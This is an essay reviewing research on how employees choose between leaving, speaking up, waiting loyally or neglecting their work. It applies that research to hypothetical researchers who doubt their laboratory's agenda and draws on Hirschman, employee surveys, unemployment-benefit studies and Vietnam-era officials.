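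Their "loyalty" means staying quietly and hopefully, not attachment in Hirschman's sense. Their "exit" is also unusually broad, including internal transfers and even thoughts about quitting that no manager would notice.

They expected three things to predict which response an employee would choose: her satisfaction before the problem arose, her investment in the job, and the quality of her alternatives. Investment meant whatever she had put into the job and would lose by leaving, such as years of service, training that is useless elsewhere, unvested retirement money and friends at work. Alternatives included early retirement and not working, as well as other jobs.

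They argued that satisfied employees should favor voice and loyalty because they want to restore a good situation and think that's possible. Employees with large investments in their jobs should do the same because they have more to protect. Good alternatives should encourage exit and voice, since an employee with somewhere to go has a reason to act and some power over her employer. An employee with poor alternatives can only wait or lose interest.

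A person's exit option combines two of these predictors, the job she could go to and what she would give up to take it. Anton's is poor on both counts. In the game of Clark and colleagues, both facts lower E, so both should make him quieter. Rusbult and colleagues expected a lack of openings to make employees quieter, but they expected having something to lose, like Anton's shares and expertise, to make employees speak up.

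### A scenario, a survey and a newsroom

In the scenario experiment, 128 psychology students at the University of Kentucky imagined being an office worker whose supervisor had told them to organize a report however they thought best. The office manager read the draft and gave them a long list of changes that they thought were unhelpful. This is closer to a researcher's position than most such studies, because the worker and the manager disagree about how to do the work. Versions of the scenario differed in whether the worker had been there for two months or two years, whether they had enjoyed the job very much, and whether another company had made them an attractive or unattractive offer. The students rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to react in each of 17 ways.

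Voice averaged 6.75 among students with an attractive offer and 6.21 among those with an unattractive one. The difference was statistically significant, but the offer had a much larger effect on exit, which averaged 5.65 with an attractive offer and 2.44 with an unattractive one. Length of service had no clear effect on voice overall, though it increased voice among students whose imaginary job had been good. Most students said they would speak up whatever their circumstances, but they may find it harder to do so with a real manager.

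In 1983 Rusbult and colleagues sent questionnaires to 864 union members who worked at a large communications utility, and 473 replied. Respondents were on average 41 years old, had 12.5 years of schooling and earned $23,200 a year. The questionnaire measured voice by asking, for example, whether respondents had made several attempts to change working conditions, had ever contacted an outside agency such as the union, and would be willing to blow the whistle.

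Rusbult and colleagues then estimated how strongly each predictor was associated with voice when the other two were held constant. The coefficient was 0.276 for alternatives and 0.164 for investment, while satisfaction had no clear association. Together, the three predictors accounted for only about 8% of the variation in voice (adjusted R-squared = 0.082). The rest came from other factors or from errors in measuring voice.

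In the newsroom experiment, 80 students spent two hours decoding reports written in "reporters' speed writing". Their supervisor, supposedly an MBA student, sat behind a one-way mirror. Over three work sessions, the task became harder and his written comments became harsher, ending with "Are you awake!" The students could switch to another task afterwards, which some expected to pay well and others expected to pay poorly.

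After each session the students rated how likely they would be to respond in various ways. Their ratings for voice averaged 4.08 on a seven-point scale when they had good alternatives and 3.81 when they had poor ones. The article reports this difference as highly significant, but with its test statistic (F = 3.07), chance would normally produce a difference at least this large about 8 percent of the time. The worsening conditions had a larger effect, raising voice from 3.58 after the first session to 4.35 after the third.

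At the end, each student chose one of four memos to send to the supervisor. The table compares good and poor alternatives on every measure and lists the survey's coefficients alongside.

| Response | Scenario, 1–9 (good / poor) | Survey coefficient for alternatives | Newsroom ratings, 1–7 (good / poor) | Memos chosen (good / poor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 5.65 / 2.44 | 0.228 | 4.18 / 2.86 | 16 / 8 |
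| Voice | 6.75 / 6.21 | 0.276 | 4.08 / 3.81 | 11 / 12 |
| Loyalty (hopeful quiet staying) | 3.90 / 4.86 | −0.041 | 3.96 / 3.99 | 6 / 7 |
| Neglect | 2.77 / 3.05 | −0.052 | 2.43 / 2.42 | 7 / 13 |

The memos are the closest measure of behavior in the three studies, and they show no sign that better alternatives produced more voice. Students with good alternatives asked to transfer more often and sent the memo about losing enthusiasm less often. Rusbult and colleagues counted this as support for their theory because they combined exit and voice as "active" responses (27 against 20), but the whole difference came from exit.

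However, the memos were a poor test of voice. The voice memo began by saying that the writer would like to keep working on the task, so a student who wanted both to transfer and to criticize the feedback had to choose between them. Barry criticized Hirschman for the same mistake of treating leaving and speaking up as a single choice. Students also could not threaten to leave for the better-paid task, because no memo let them offer to stay on condition that the supervisor changed his methods. With only 40 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

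The experiments and the survey have different weaknesses. In the experiments, Rusbult and colleagues assigned the alternatives at random, so any difference in voice must come from the alternatives or from chance, but the students risked almost nothing by speaking up. The utility workers in the survey faced real risks, but their job prospects were not randomly assigned, so any link between prospects and voice could have other explanations. Confident people may both complain more and rate their prospects more highly. Complaining could also improve an employee's view of her alternatives, if a hostile answer leads her to look for work and she discovers that other employers want her.

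The measures of voice were also weak. Alpha, a common check on questionnaire scales, approaches 1 when people answer a scale's questions consistently, and many researchers regard 0.7 as the minimum. The voice scale's alpha was 0.45 in the scenario experiment, 0.57 in the survey and 0.77 in the newsroom. Rusbult and colleagues pointed out that someone who talks to her supervisor won't necessarily do anything else that counts as voice. Averaging such different acts could hide a strong effect on one of them. For example, job prospects might strongly affect whether people blow the whistle but have little effect on whether they mention a problem to the boss.

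### What the survey implies for a specialist

A researcher who has specialized in one laboratory's methods often has much invested in her job and few alternatives to it. In the utility survey, greater investment was associated with more voice, and poorer alternatives with less.

To compare the strength of the two pulls, we need their coefficients on the same scale. The article doesn't label them as standardized, meaning that every variable is measured in standard deviations, a common unit for how far people typically differ from the average. But they must be, because calculating standardized coefficients from the article's correlations gives almost exactly the same values. Someone who is one standard deviation above average in investment, one below average in alternatives, and average in satisfaction would then score 0.164 − 0.276 = −0.112 on voice. This is about a tenth of a standard deviation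 below average, or 0.14 of a point on the survey's five-point scale.

The same sum for other combinations gives these predicted levels of voice, in standard deviations from the average:

| | Poor alternatives | Good alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| **Little invested** | −0.44 | +0.11 |
| **Much invested** | −0.11 | +0.44 |

Anton belongs in the bottom left-hand cell. Ruth, whose shares have vested and whose skills are useful anywhere, is closer to the top right. We would expect people to speak up most when they have put years into the laboratory but could easily leave, like a senior scientist whom every competitor would hire. A recent recruit with no other offers would speak up least.

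These figures are only an illustration. The margin of error around −0.112 runs from about −0.23 to just above zero, so the two effects may cancel out. Individuals also vary far more than these averages do. If voice follows a bell curve, an employee like Anton would still speak up more than an employee like Ruth in about 43 of every 100 randomly chosen pairs.

The sum also assumes that each effect is the same for everyone, which is doubtful. In both experiments, investment encouraged voice mainly when the job was otherwise satisfying. The survey showed a weak trend in the same direction, but there investment was associated with voice only among men. If investment makes no difference for a particular specialist, her predicted value falls to −0.28.

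The survey's measure of investment also covered more than specialization, since it included friends at work and a pleasant community as well as training that was useless elsewhere. The newsroom experiment isolated training by teaching some students the speed writing they would need for their task and giving others a general introduction to newsroom work. Voice averaged 3.91 among the students taught speed writing and 3.98 among the others. Ten minutes with training materials is a weak substitute for years spent on one laboratory's methods, but the result gives no reason to think that specialized skill by itself makes people speak up.

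### Later surveys of employees

Rusbult and Lowery (1985), in *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, had already tested a version of the theory on American civil servants, using a 1979 federal survey of employee attitudes. Better job alternatives were associated with more exit and more voice, as they expected, and with less neglect. Contrary to their expectations, better alternatives were also associated with more loyalty, meaning waiting hopefully for things to improve. One possible explanation is that able employees both attract outside offers and get on well with their agencies. If so, some of the link between alternatives and voice may also reflect ability rather than bargaining power.

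Farrell and Rusbult's later meta-analysis, *Exploring the exit, voice, loyalty, and neglect typology* (1992), pooled five studies from their own research program. Ten of their twelve predictions held up, including that good alternatives and large investments would each encourage voice. The results did not reliably support the other two, that good alternatives would discourage loyalty and that large investments would discourage exit. The pattern for voice was therefore not limited to one utility company, but the same researchers designed all five studies, so they may share the same flaws.

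Management scholars later looked more at whether employees intended to leave than at whether they could. In *Quitting before leaving*, Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008) studied 499 restaurant managers and found that those more inclined to leave suggested improvements to their superiors less often. Poor relations with a boss, or abuse by one, seemed to reduce voice partly by making managers want to leave. Emotional commitment to the company did not predict voice, which fits poorly with Hirschman's claim that attachment encourages people to speak up.

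In the utility survey, by contrast, employees who thought about quitting reported more voice (a correlation of 0.21). The two studies may have measured different acts. Calling in the union counted as voice in the utility survey, whereas Burris and colleagues studied suggestions for improvement. An employee who is about to leave may see no point in offering the company ideas but still be willing to file a complaint against it.

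The restaurant study also shows why we should distinguish having an exit option from having decided to use it. While Ruth is considering her two offers, she has a reason to argue for testing and can credibly threaten to leave. Once she accepts one, she gains little from improving her old laboratory's agenda, unless she cares about the outcome wherever she works. Her answers to a survey that covered only her job prospects would be the same before and after she accepted.

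People may also leave because nobody acted on what they said. In *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, McClean, Burris and Detert (2013) collected data from 136 restaurants at two points in time. Restaurants with more voice had lower turnover when managers were open to change, took part in decisions and had access to resources, but higher turnover when managers lacked these characteristics. If research laboratories work the same way, a sympathetic team leader with no say over the budget could lose more critics than a skeptical director who sometimes reallocates posts. A survey taken after those critics left would then miss many of the people who had argued hardest.

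*A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and LePine, 2017) combined a much larger body of research. It grouped the influences on voice into personality, job attitudes, emotions and beliefs, leaders' behavior, and context. Job alternatives were not a separate category, although they were one of the three main predictors in the 1988 theory.

Promotive voice means suggesting ways to do things better, and prohibitive voice means warning about what is going wrong. Employees who made more suggestions tended to perform better, while those who gave more warnings tended to perform worse. Poor performers may give more warnings, warnings may take time away from other work, or managers may give critics lower ratings. If the last explanation is right, Anton would be safer proposing a testing project than arguing that interpretability will fail, even though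 he would need much the same evidence for both.

Nearly all of these findings depend on somebody's judgment of how much an employee speaks up, and those judgments differ. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* compared the views of 7,578 restaurant employees with those of their 335 general managers and concluded that neither side's view alone fully captures how voice affects what happens to employees. A researcher may remember objecting to the agenda at three meetings while her director remembers a few questions about scheduling. If people with good job prospects are also more confident about how forceful they have been, surveys will exaggerate the link between having other job options and speaking up.

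### When dismissal becomes more costly

Economists have avoided some of these problems by studying changes in job prospects that employees did not cause. Unemployment insurance is useful here because it determines how badly off a person will be if her employer dismisses her for complaining. In the game with persuasion, the theory predicts that if a failed argument carries a one-in-five risk of dismissal, halving Anton's loss from dismissal lowers the chance of success he needs from about 37 percent to about 29 percent.

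Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, examined large increases in unemployment benefits in the United States. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which then found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were evidently not all groundless. The effect was concentrated in firms where Heese and Pérez-Cavazos judged retaliation more likely, for example because employee relations were poor. We would expect this pattern if employees had been keeping quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

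*Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) examines a cut in unemployment benefits. In July 2013, North Carolina reduced its maximum weekly benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum period from 26 weeks to 20 because its insurance fund was running out of money, not because the job market had worsened. Dahl and Knepper looked at sexual harassment complaints to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination.

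Nobody can count complaints that people decide not to make, so Dahl and Knepper used an indirect measure. If losing a job would hurt people more, those with weaker cases should be the first to keep quiet, and the remaining cases should be stronger on average. Suppose that 95 people in a state would normally complain and that the agency would uphold 20 of their cases, or 21 percent. If the 24 people with the weakest cases keep quiet, the agency upholds 20 out of 71, or 28 percent. Dahl and Knepper found that the share of North Carolina complaints with merit rose by 7 percentage points from 21 percent, relative to other Southern states. Under the example's simple assumptions, about a quarter of the people who would have complained kept quiet.

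Higher unemployment had a similar but much smaller effect. Each additional percentage point of unemployment raised the share of complaints with merit by roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of its usual level. Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" also rose steeply during the Great Recession, while the number of formal complaints barely changed.

This evidence has its own weakness, because Dahl and Knepper, in a study published in the *American Economic Review* in March 2026, infer silence from the quality of complaints. The total number of complaints seems to have risen slightly with unemployment. Dahl and Knepper think employers let harassment get worse when victims were less likely to report it, and the small rise in complaints concealed a larger rise in silence. Their argument assumes that harassment becomes more severe only because fewer people report it. If hard times made harassment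 worse for some other reason, complaints would also become stronger, though a cut in benefits is less likely than a recession to have that effect.

Other studies examine pressures familiar to research staff. Grittner and Johnson found that an American immigration enforcement program made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about poor working conditions, and that injuries then increased. Anton has a milder version of the same worry because he is on a work permit. Sockin and colleagues studied changes in the law on nondisclosure agreements, which forbid employees to reveal certain information about their employer. Where the law made these agreements less restrictive, employees rated their firms lower in reviews and mentioned bullying or harassment more often.

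The benefit studies are the best evidence that having a bad fallback keeps people from speaking up. They support the explanation that people keep quiet because they fear dismissal, rather than because they can't threaten to leave. Benefits make dismissal less painful, but few employees would rather live on them than keep their jobs, so higher benefits seldom make a threat to leave credible. A year's savings might therefore increase Anton's willingness to speak up more than Ruth's, because she already has two offers.

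### From utility workers to researchers

The employees in these studies differ from researchers in ways that could change the results. The utility workers had a union, which could take up their complaints and perhaps protect them from retaliation, and contacting it counted as voice. Researchers without a union have to put their own names to a memo or organize their colleagues. But researchers are expected to criticize each other's experiments as part of their job, while a restaurant manager who questions the company's plans every week may seem difficult. Poor job prospects may therefore have little effect on whether researchers raise technical objections, and more effect on whether they say the whole program is a mistake.

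Having good alternatives also means something different for researchers who object to their organization's agenda. The utility survey covered whether workers could find a job with better pay, nicer colleagues, more interesting work and so on, but not whether another employer's goals would suit them better. A researcher may have several well-paid offers from laboratories with the same agenda she objects to. Her alternatives would score as excellent on the survey, though moving to one of those laboratories would do almost nothing to resolve her objection. She could still threaten to leave if she valued the pay enough, but her director might reasonably doubt that she would.

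Most of the complaints concerned bad supervision, dangerous conditions or harassment, which few managers would openly defend. Arguments over an organization's purpose are rarer in these studies. The Cobb County Courier's *Civil servant exodus* reports interviews with US federal employees who faced such a dispute. One longtime State Department employee, who had served under both parties, complained that the new administration had disregarded the need to promote democracy and transparency. About 80 percent of the interviewees felt that their values and professional standards conflicted with what political leaders expected of them. But the article does not compare the interviewees' job prospects, so we cannot tell whether those who spoke up were the ones who could most easily leave.

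## Why do some researchers who disagree stay and say little?

Anton seems to keep quiet because he has a work permit to protect, unvested shares and nowhere suitable to go. People with excellent prospects also keep quiet, and their reasons may differ from his. One of his colleagues may be fond of the laboratory and expect the director to come around. She may fear that speaking up would damage her career, or think that nobody would listen. Or she may believe that the laboratory would do more harm without her.

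Outside observers can't tell these reasons apart until something changes. The table shows what we should expect from each reason on its own if a good outside offer arrives or the agenda visibly fails.

| Reason for keeping quiet | A good outside offer arrives | The agenda visibly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment, and hope of improvement | She hesitates, and may decline an offer that is only slightly better than her present job. | She speaks up, because she has been waiting for this moment. If nothing changes, she loses hope and leaves. |
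| Fear of the cost of speaking | She speaks more freely or leaves, since dismissal would no longer hurt much. | She speaks once others have, but not if the director is looking for someone to blame. |
| Belief that speaking is useless | She accepts it and gives a polite reason for going. | She speaks only if the failure seems to have opened the director's mind. |
| Belief that leaving would make things worse | She declines, unless the new job would give her more influence over the same problem. | She stays if the failure is dangerous, but feels freer to go if it is only a waste of money. |

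Most people probably have more than one of these reasons, and may not know which weighs most with them until the offer comes.

### Fear and futility

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large city university. Of the 40, 34 had at some time felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. Another quarter or so could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects, and most of these could discuss a particular task or project but not wider concerns about the organization. A researcher might likewise point out a flaw in an experiment but never question the agenda it served. Nine interviewees said they could not voice disagreement with company policies, decisions or a boss's position.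 One man at a nonprofit said that he and his colleagues generally did not tell project directors about "holes in the research process".

Twelve of the 40 feared that others would label them troublemakers or complainers, and 11 feared damaging relationships they relied on. Ten thought that speaking up would achieve nothing. Nine feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, and eight worried about hurting someone else. These numbers are too close to support a ranking, but losing the job was clearly not everyone's main fear.

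Milliken and colleagues suggested how being labeled a troublemaker could do lasting damage to an employee. Once colleagues see her that way, they hear her questions as attempts to cause trouble and stop inviting her to discussions. She then loses the information and help she needs, which hurts her work and her career. A researcher who depends on colleagues for data, code and computing time is especially vulnerable. An outside job offer would protect her if she were dismissed, but in a small field the label might follow her to the new job.

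Employees also learned to keep quiet from how their colleagues' complaints were received. A woman at a financial firm knew that a colleague had already made the same complaint as hers, and that the boss had replied "you got what you deserved". A bad response to one memo can therefore discourage other people from speaking up. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it.

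Milliken and colleagues asked people to explain their own silence, and some may have cited fear for a colleague's feelings because it sounds more respectable than fear of losing a bonus. Milliken and colleagues also did not record what other jobs the interviewees could get. But the interviewees were part-time MBA students, who were presumably improving their prospects, so it is unlikely that most of them kept quiet because they couldn't leave their jobs.

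James Detert and Amy Edmondson's *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) casts doubt on the idea that employees weigh up the risk each time. Their four studies began with interviews of about 190 people at a high-technology company and ended with surveys. They identified five beliefs that people take for granted about speaking to a boss:

- that he will take criticism of a project as criticism of himself
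- that one needs solid data or a solution before speaking
- that one should not go over his head
- that one should not embarrass him in public
- that speaking up harms a career

Detert and Edmondson found that people kept quiet more when they held more strongly to beliefs such as needing solid data before speaking up, even after accounting for other influences on silence. That requirement is particularly hard for someone who doubts a research agenda to meet, because the data may be ten years away. A good offer from another employer should ease a researcher's fear of dismissal, but it may not change her behavior at all if she learned in her first job never to contradict a director in a meeting.

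NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three more recent studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. People who felt powerless were more likely to keep quiet, but this effect was weaker when their supervisor seemed open to hearing from them. Powerlessness could silence people through fear or through a sense of futility, and we can't tell which from these results.

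A director who wants to hear objections needs to know whether researchers stay quiet out of fear or a sense of futility, because the remedies differ. A believable promise not to retaliate will reassure a frightened researcher, but one who thinks objections are useless will wait to see whether one changes anything. Milliken and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 1989 article by Michael Withey and William Cooper, in which employees were more likely to raise a concern when they expected it to be addressed.

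### Attached, or stuck?

Withey and Cooper also questioned what surveys of loyalty were measuring. In *Predicting Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (1989), they followed employees over time in two studies and concluded that those who scored high on loyalty looked more like people trapped in an organization than like its supporters. If so, a survey in which "loyal" employees seldom complain may show only that trapped employees seldom complain, without testing Hirschman's claim about attachment.

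Questionnaires can make it hard to tell loyalty from a lack of alternatives. Someone who trusts the director and someone who cannot get another job may both agree that they are waiting for the problem to pass. In the scenario experiment by Rusbult and colleagues, students who imagined an attractive job offer gave lower ratings to patient waiting, as we would expect if some people wait only because they have no better option. But in Rusbult and Lowery's study, civil servants with better alternatives reported more patient waiting, which a lack of options does not explain. The scores evidently mix trust with a lack of options, in proportions that vary between workplaces. In 1992, Joanne Leck and David Saunders proposed calling the behavior "patience" and keeping "loyalty" for the feeling, which would at least stop people from inferring one from the other.

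Asking staff whether they would accept other job offers is a simple way to separate loyalty from other reasons for staying. The business journalist Edward Prewitt reported on a survey by Walker Information, a firm that sells loyalty measurements, which distinguished "truly loyal" employees, who would resist other offers and recommend their employer, from those who felt trapped and those who were staying until something better came along. Only 30 percent of respondents counted as truly loyal. The figure deserves little weight, since the source is commercial and turning down an imaginary job requires no sacrifice, but the question is the right one. For researchers, a more precise question is whether they would take an equally well-paid post at a laboratory whose agenda they preferred, since anyone who says no is attached to something other than the pay.

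Attachment to an organization may also change what people think is worth complaining about. In ASU News' *The downside to employee loyalty* (2026), a researcher explains that people who strongly value loyalty to their employer are more likely to judge unpaid work reasonable or deserved, and may think of it as "paying your dues". They stay quiet because they don't think they have a complaint. A junior researcher might see two years on a project she considers pointless the same way. However, the research concerned unpaid work, and a scientist may tolerate unfair treatment more easily than what she believes is a scientific mistake.

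### Neglect

An attached researcher may work hard on an agenda she doubts to help her colleagues, and a stuck one may do so to get the publications she needs to leave. A researcher who neglects the agenda may still run the scheduled experiments, but she proposes no new ones, doesn't check odd results, and saves her best hours for a side project.

Silence can come before withdrawal. An information systems worker interviewed by Milliken and colleagues had raised a concern about some policies. His employer told him to shut up and said he was becoming a troublemaker. He said he would have kept raising it, but he could not risk his job, and he had gone into "a detached mode". Milliken and colleagues thought that employees who come to see speaking up as futile might become apathetic and withdraw.

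The survey by Rusbult and colleagues showed no clear link between neglect and having poor alternatives to the job. *The Impact of Psychological Contract Violations on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (1999) points instead to broken promises, which include any promise that employees believe their employer made, written or not. In a sample of more than 800 managers, those who reported more broken promises also reported more exit, voice and neglect, and less loyalty. Circumstances such as the availability of attractive jobs affected how strongly broken promises led to exit, but not how strongly they led to neglect. On this evidence, a researcher hired to do testing and then moved to interpretability is more likely to slacken than one who knew the agenda when she joined, even if both could easily leave.

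A good offer may not tempt a researcher who has already stopped making an effort, if her present job pays well and leaves her afternoons free. When the agenda fails, she may feel vindicated, although her neglect contributed to the failure. Neglect therefore makes the failure weaker evidence that the agenda was wrong. If half the team has been working listlessly, the director can say that nobody gave the agenda a fair test, and he may be right.

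### Staying to prevent the worst

Hirschman's discussion of "public goods (and evils)" in chapter 7 of his book gives the most principled reason for staying. People who cannot escape an organization's effects have a reason to keep criticizing it after they leave, but they may also have a reason not to leave at all. If an official's resignation would make a reckless war worse, and he would have to live with the results, he has a reason to stay even if he feels no affection or fear. The same is true of a researcher who expects her laboratory's safeguards to fail.

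People usually become readier to leave as an organization gets worse. Hirschman saw that the conviction that one must stay "to prevent the worst" can instead grow stronger, because there is more harm to prevent. He thought this conviction was usually an excuse for opportunism, but he reluctantly conceded that it might be sound when an organization, such as the government of a great power, could cause a catastrophe. In that case, he thought, the world needs "a measure of spinelessness" among its more enlightened officials, so that some are still inside and influential when the crisis comes.

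Invented figures can illustrate the argument. Suppose that staying leaves a researcher 8 units worse off than taking another employer's job offer, and that she measures the threatened harm in the same units. She prevents some percentage of that harm by staying. If she leaves, her replacement will prevent some of it, and she can prevent a little more from outside by publishing her criticisms.

| Situation | Harm threatened | She prevents inside | Replacement prevents | She prevents outside | Harm averted by staying | Decision |
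|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 3 | Leave |
| The danger grows | 400 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 12 | Stay |
| Colleagues stop listening to her | 400 | 4% | 2% | 1% | 4 | Leave |
| The danger grows again | 1,000 | 4% | 2% | 1% | 10 | Stay |
| Her replacement would be as good | 1,000 | 4% | 4% | 1% | −10 | Leave |

Her influence is the easiest premise to check. If it is real, she should be able to name decisions that went differently because of her. She also has to weigh that influence against whatever her own work contributes to the harm. An excellent engineer who wins one small concession a year may advance a bad program more than she restrains it.

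The second premise is that her replacement would be worse. A laboratory that hires people for their belief in its agenda will probably replace a doubter with an enthusiast. But if many qualified applicants share her doubts, the next person may argue just as well, and she could help more from outside. She is a poor judge of this, since few people believe someone else would do their job equally well.

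The calculation doesn't set a point at which she should leave. Her influence fell by a third between the second row and the fourth, but the growing danger made up for it. As long as she believes she does a little more good inside than she and her replacement would do otherwise, a large enough threat will always justify staying another year. She also makes all these estimates herself, and she stands to lose her salary and friends if they favor leaving. One safeguard is to choose in advance which decision must change for her to stay, and by what date, and to tell someone who will remember. Another is to settle what she would refuse to work on regardless of the calculation.

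Hirschman's concession came with the condition that the people who stay must speak up when the crisis arrives. Someone who has kept quiet for ten years may have lost the habit of objecting, and colleagues may not realize she is serious when she finally does. Some safety researchers at AI companies have defended staying on similar grounds, and the same doubts apply to them.

### The officials who stayed through Vietnam

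In chapter 8, Hirschman asked why American officials who opposed the Vietnam War had not resigned in protest. Their staying puzzled him because Americans had so often preferred exit, from the emigrants who left Europe to the settlers who went west. He drew on James Thomson's *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), an insider's account in *The Atlantic*. Thomson had been an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966.

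Thomson thought the government had neutralized its dissenters by making them feel at home, which he called domestication. When Undersecretary of State George Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate, and they periodically asked for his views as the war escalated. Thomson supposed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt they had given the case against the war a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed it when his White House superior called him his "favorite dove".

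Hirschman added that an official dissenter becomes predictable, so colleagues can discount his objections in advance. By accepting the role, he also shows that he means to stay, which gives up the threat of resigning. In Clark and colleagues' game, the organization can safely ignore such a person. Ball spoke up repeatedly, so counting only acts of voice would have made the administration seem remarkably open.

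Other officials held back their objections because of what Thomson called the "effectiveness" trap. An official's effectiveness, a mixture of training, style and connections, was his most valuable asset, and he could lose it by opposing the wrong policy at the wrong time. So he gave way on one issue to keep his influence for the next, where the same reasoning applied, and he might never use that influence to prevent harm.

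Thomson's account of how experts were replaced gives some support to those who stayed. As the experts grew more pessimistic, the government replaced them with "can-do guys", energetic and loyal men who lacked their knowledge. But the experts who stayed still lost influence, because senior generalists took over the most sensitive decisions and excluded them. Thomson allowed that matters might have gotten worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier, and nobody can rule that out.

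Some of the silent officials were rich and famous and did not fear poverty, but they feared losing their connection with power. Thomson noted that a minister in a parliamentary system can resign and still speak from the back benches, while an American official who resigns has no equivalent position. These officials could leave for well-paid jobs, but would have little influence in them. A survey question about finding another well-paid job would miss this. For a researcher, the equivalent of the back benches would be a university post where she could keep working on the same problem.

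The other reasons for silence also applied. Career diplomats remembered that Senate committees had pilloried colleagues for reporting frankly from China during the Second World War. Thomson and many others kept going through 1965 and 1966, after the bombing had begun, by telling themselves that the two sides would "be in a conference in six months".

Insiders may have had some effect in the end. The New York Review of Books praised a memoir by Townsend Hoopes, a Pentagon official who turned against the Vietnam War, for its inside account of how Johnson was finally led to de-escalate. But by the time Johnson did so in 1968, the Tet offensive had shaken confidence in the war and he had a new secretary of defense, so we cannot credit the change to the people who had stayed and waited since 1965. Participants also tend to emphasize their own importance when they write memoirs.

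Thomson left in 1966 and went back to Cambridge, Massachusetts, to teach. Before that, he and other doubters had spent much of their time on public relations, because their superiors thought doubters were best at soothing critics. One colleague, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days drafting replies to important critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. In September 1965 Thomson prepared a White House pamphlet entitled *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to have a question mark added to the title.

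## When do people who cannot leave come to defend the agenda?

Thomson wrote a pamphlet defending a war he opposed, and writing it did not change his mind. Other people do come to believe what they say for their employer. Hirschman expected this of members who had sacrificed a lot to join an organization, and psychologists have since looked for the same effect in people who think they can't leave one. Their evidence is weaker than the idea's fame suggests. A researcher who defends an agenda she used to doubt may also have heard a good argument for it.

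### A high price to get in

In most of Hirschman's discussion of loyalty, members know that their organization is getting worse. In chapter 7 he also considered members who would rather not know. He relied on the psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. Festinger held that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts are inconsistent, and that they try to relieve the discomfort. Suppose that Anton moved to another country to join the laboratory, for less money than he could have earned at home. The thought that he gave up a lot to be there conflicts with the thought that the work is pointless. Since he cannot undo the move, he can relieve the discomfort by coming to think more highly of the work.

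Hirschman concluded that members who gave up a lot to join will be slow to admit decline, and so will start complaining later than others. Once they do admit it, he expected them to complain harder, because their sacrifice will have been worthwhile only if somebody repairs the organization. A researcher who gave up a lot to join might spend two years explaining away every failed experiment, then write more critical memos in the third year than any colleague.

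This sequence fits an organization in decline better than one whose staff disagree with its agenda. A laboratory whose results nobody can reproduce will eventually embarrass even its most devoted members, but a disputed agenda may produce no undeniable failure for ten years, so a researcher could spend much of her career in the first phase.

Hirschman also discussed organizations that punish people for leaving, with penalties ranging from the loss of friends to the loss of a livelihood or a life. A high penalty weakens the threat to leave. But people are born into families and nations, so they have no difficult entry to justify, and he thought that being unable to leave might even encourage them to speak up. Gangs and totalitarian parties are hard both to join and to leave, and he suggested that this difference might explain why families and nations have lasted longer. Research laboratories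 are also hard to join and to leave, though far less so than gangs or totalitarian parties. Candidates compete for years to get in, and those who later leave forfeit shares or specialized skills.

### The experiment in Appendix E

Hirschman wrote the book during a fellowship at Stanford. Adelman recounts that the psychologist Serge Moscovici gave a paper there on how small groups sway majorities. Two Stanford psychologists, Philip Zimbardo and Mark Snyder, helped Hirschman design a test of his claim about initiation, and he printed the design as Appendix E. The plan was to put people through a severe or a mild initiation into a group, let the group disappoint them, and see who worked hardest to improve it.

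The three men do not appear to have published any results, and they probably never ran the experiment. Hirschman's prediction is about how opinions change over time, so testing it would require measuring them more than once. Severely initiated members should be less critical than the other group at the first meeting and more critical at a later one.

The first half of the prediction already had some support. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, recruited 63 college women for discussions about the psychology of sex. A third of them first had to read twelve obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter. Another third read five milder words, and the rest read nothing. Each woman then listened through headphones to what she believed was her new group talking. Aronson and Mills had in fact recorded a discussion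 of the sexual behavior of lower animals and made it as dull as they could.

The women rated the discussion and the people in it on 17 scales, with a maximum total of 255. The average total was 195 for those who had read the obscene words, 171 for those who took the mild test and 170 for those who took no test. Psychologists call this effort justification because people seem to raise their opinion of a thing to match what they went through to get it.

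The reading might have raised the ratings in another way, such as by making the women curious about what the group would discuss next. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson therefore repeated the study in 1966 with electric shocks instead of the reading. Stronger shocks raised ratings of a dull group when the women thought the shocks were part of getting into the group, but not when they thought the shocks were unrelated.

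### What has survived replication

Both experiments were small, and they measured liking within minutes of the unpleasant experience. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint commentary, collects evidence from outside the laboratory that counts against the theory. Harsher hazing does not predict greater solidarity in fraternities, conscripts do not come to justify their service in the way the theory predicts, and cults tend not to survive failed prophecies.

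Some of these cases count more against effort justification than others. Dissonance theorists usually say that people must feel they chose to do the unpleasant thing. A conscript did not choose, so he is a poor test of the theory. The hazing result is stronger evidence against it, because students choose to join a fraternity, and hazing is close to what Aronson and Mills claimed to have reproduced on a small scale.

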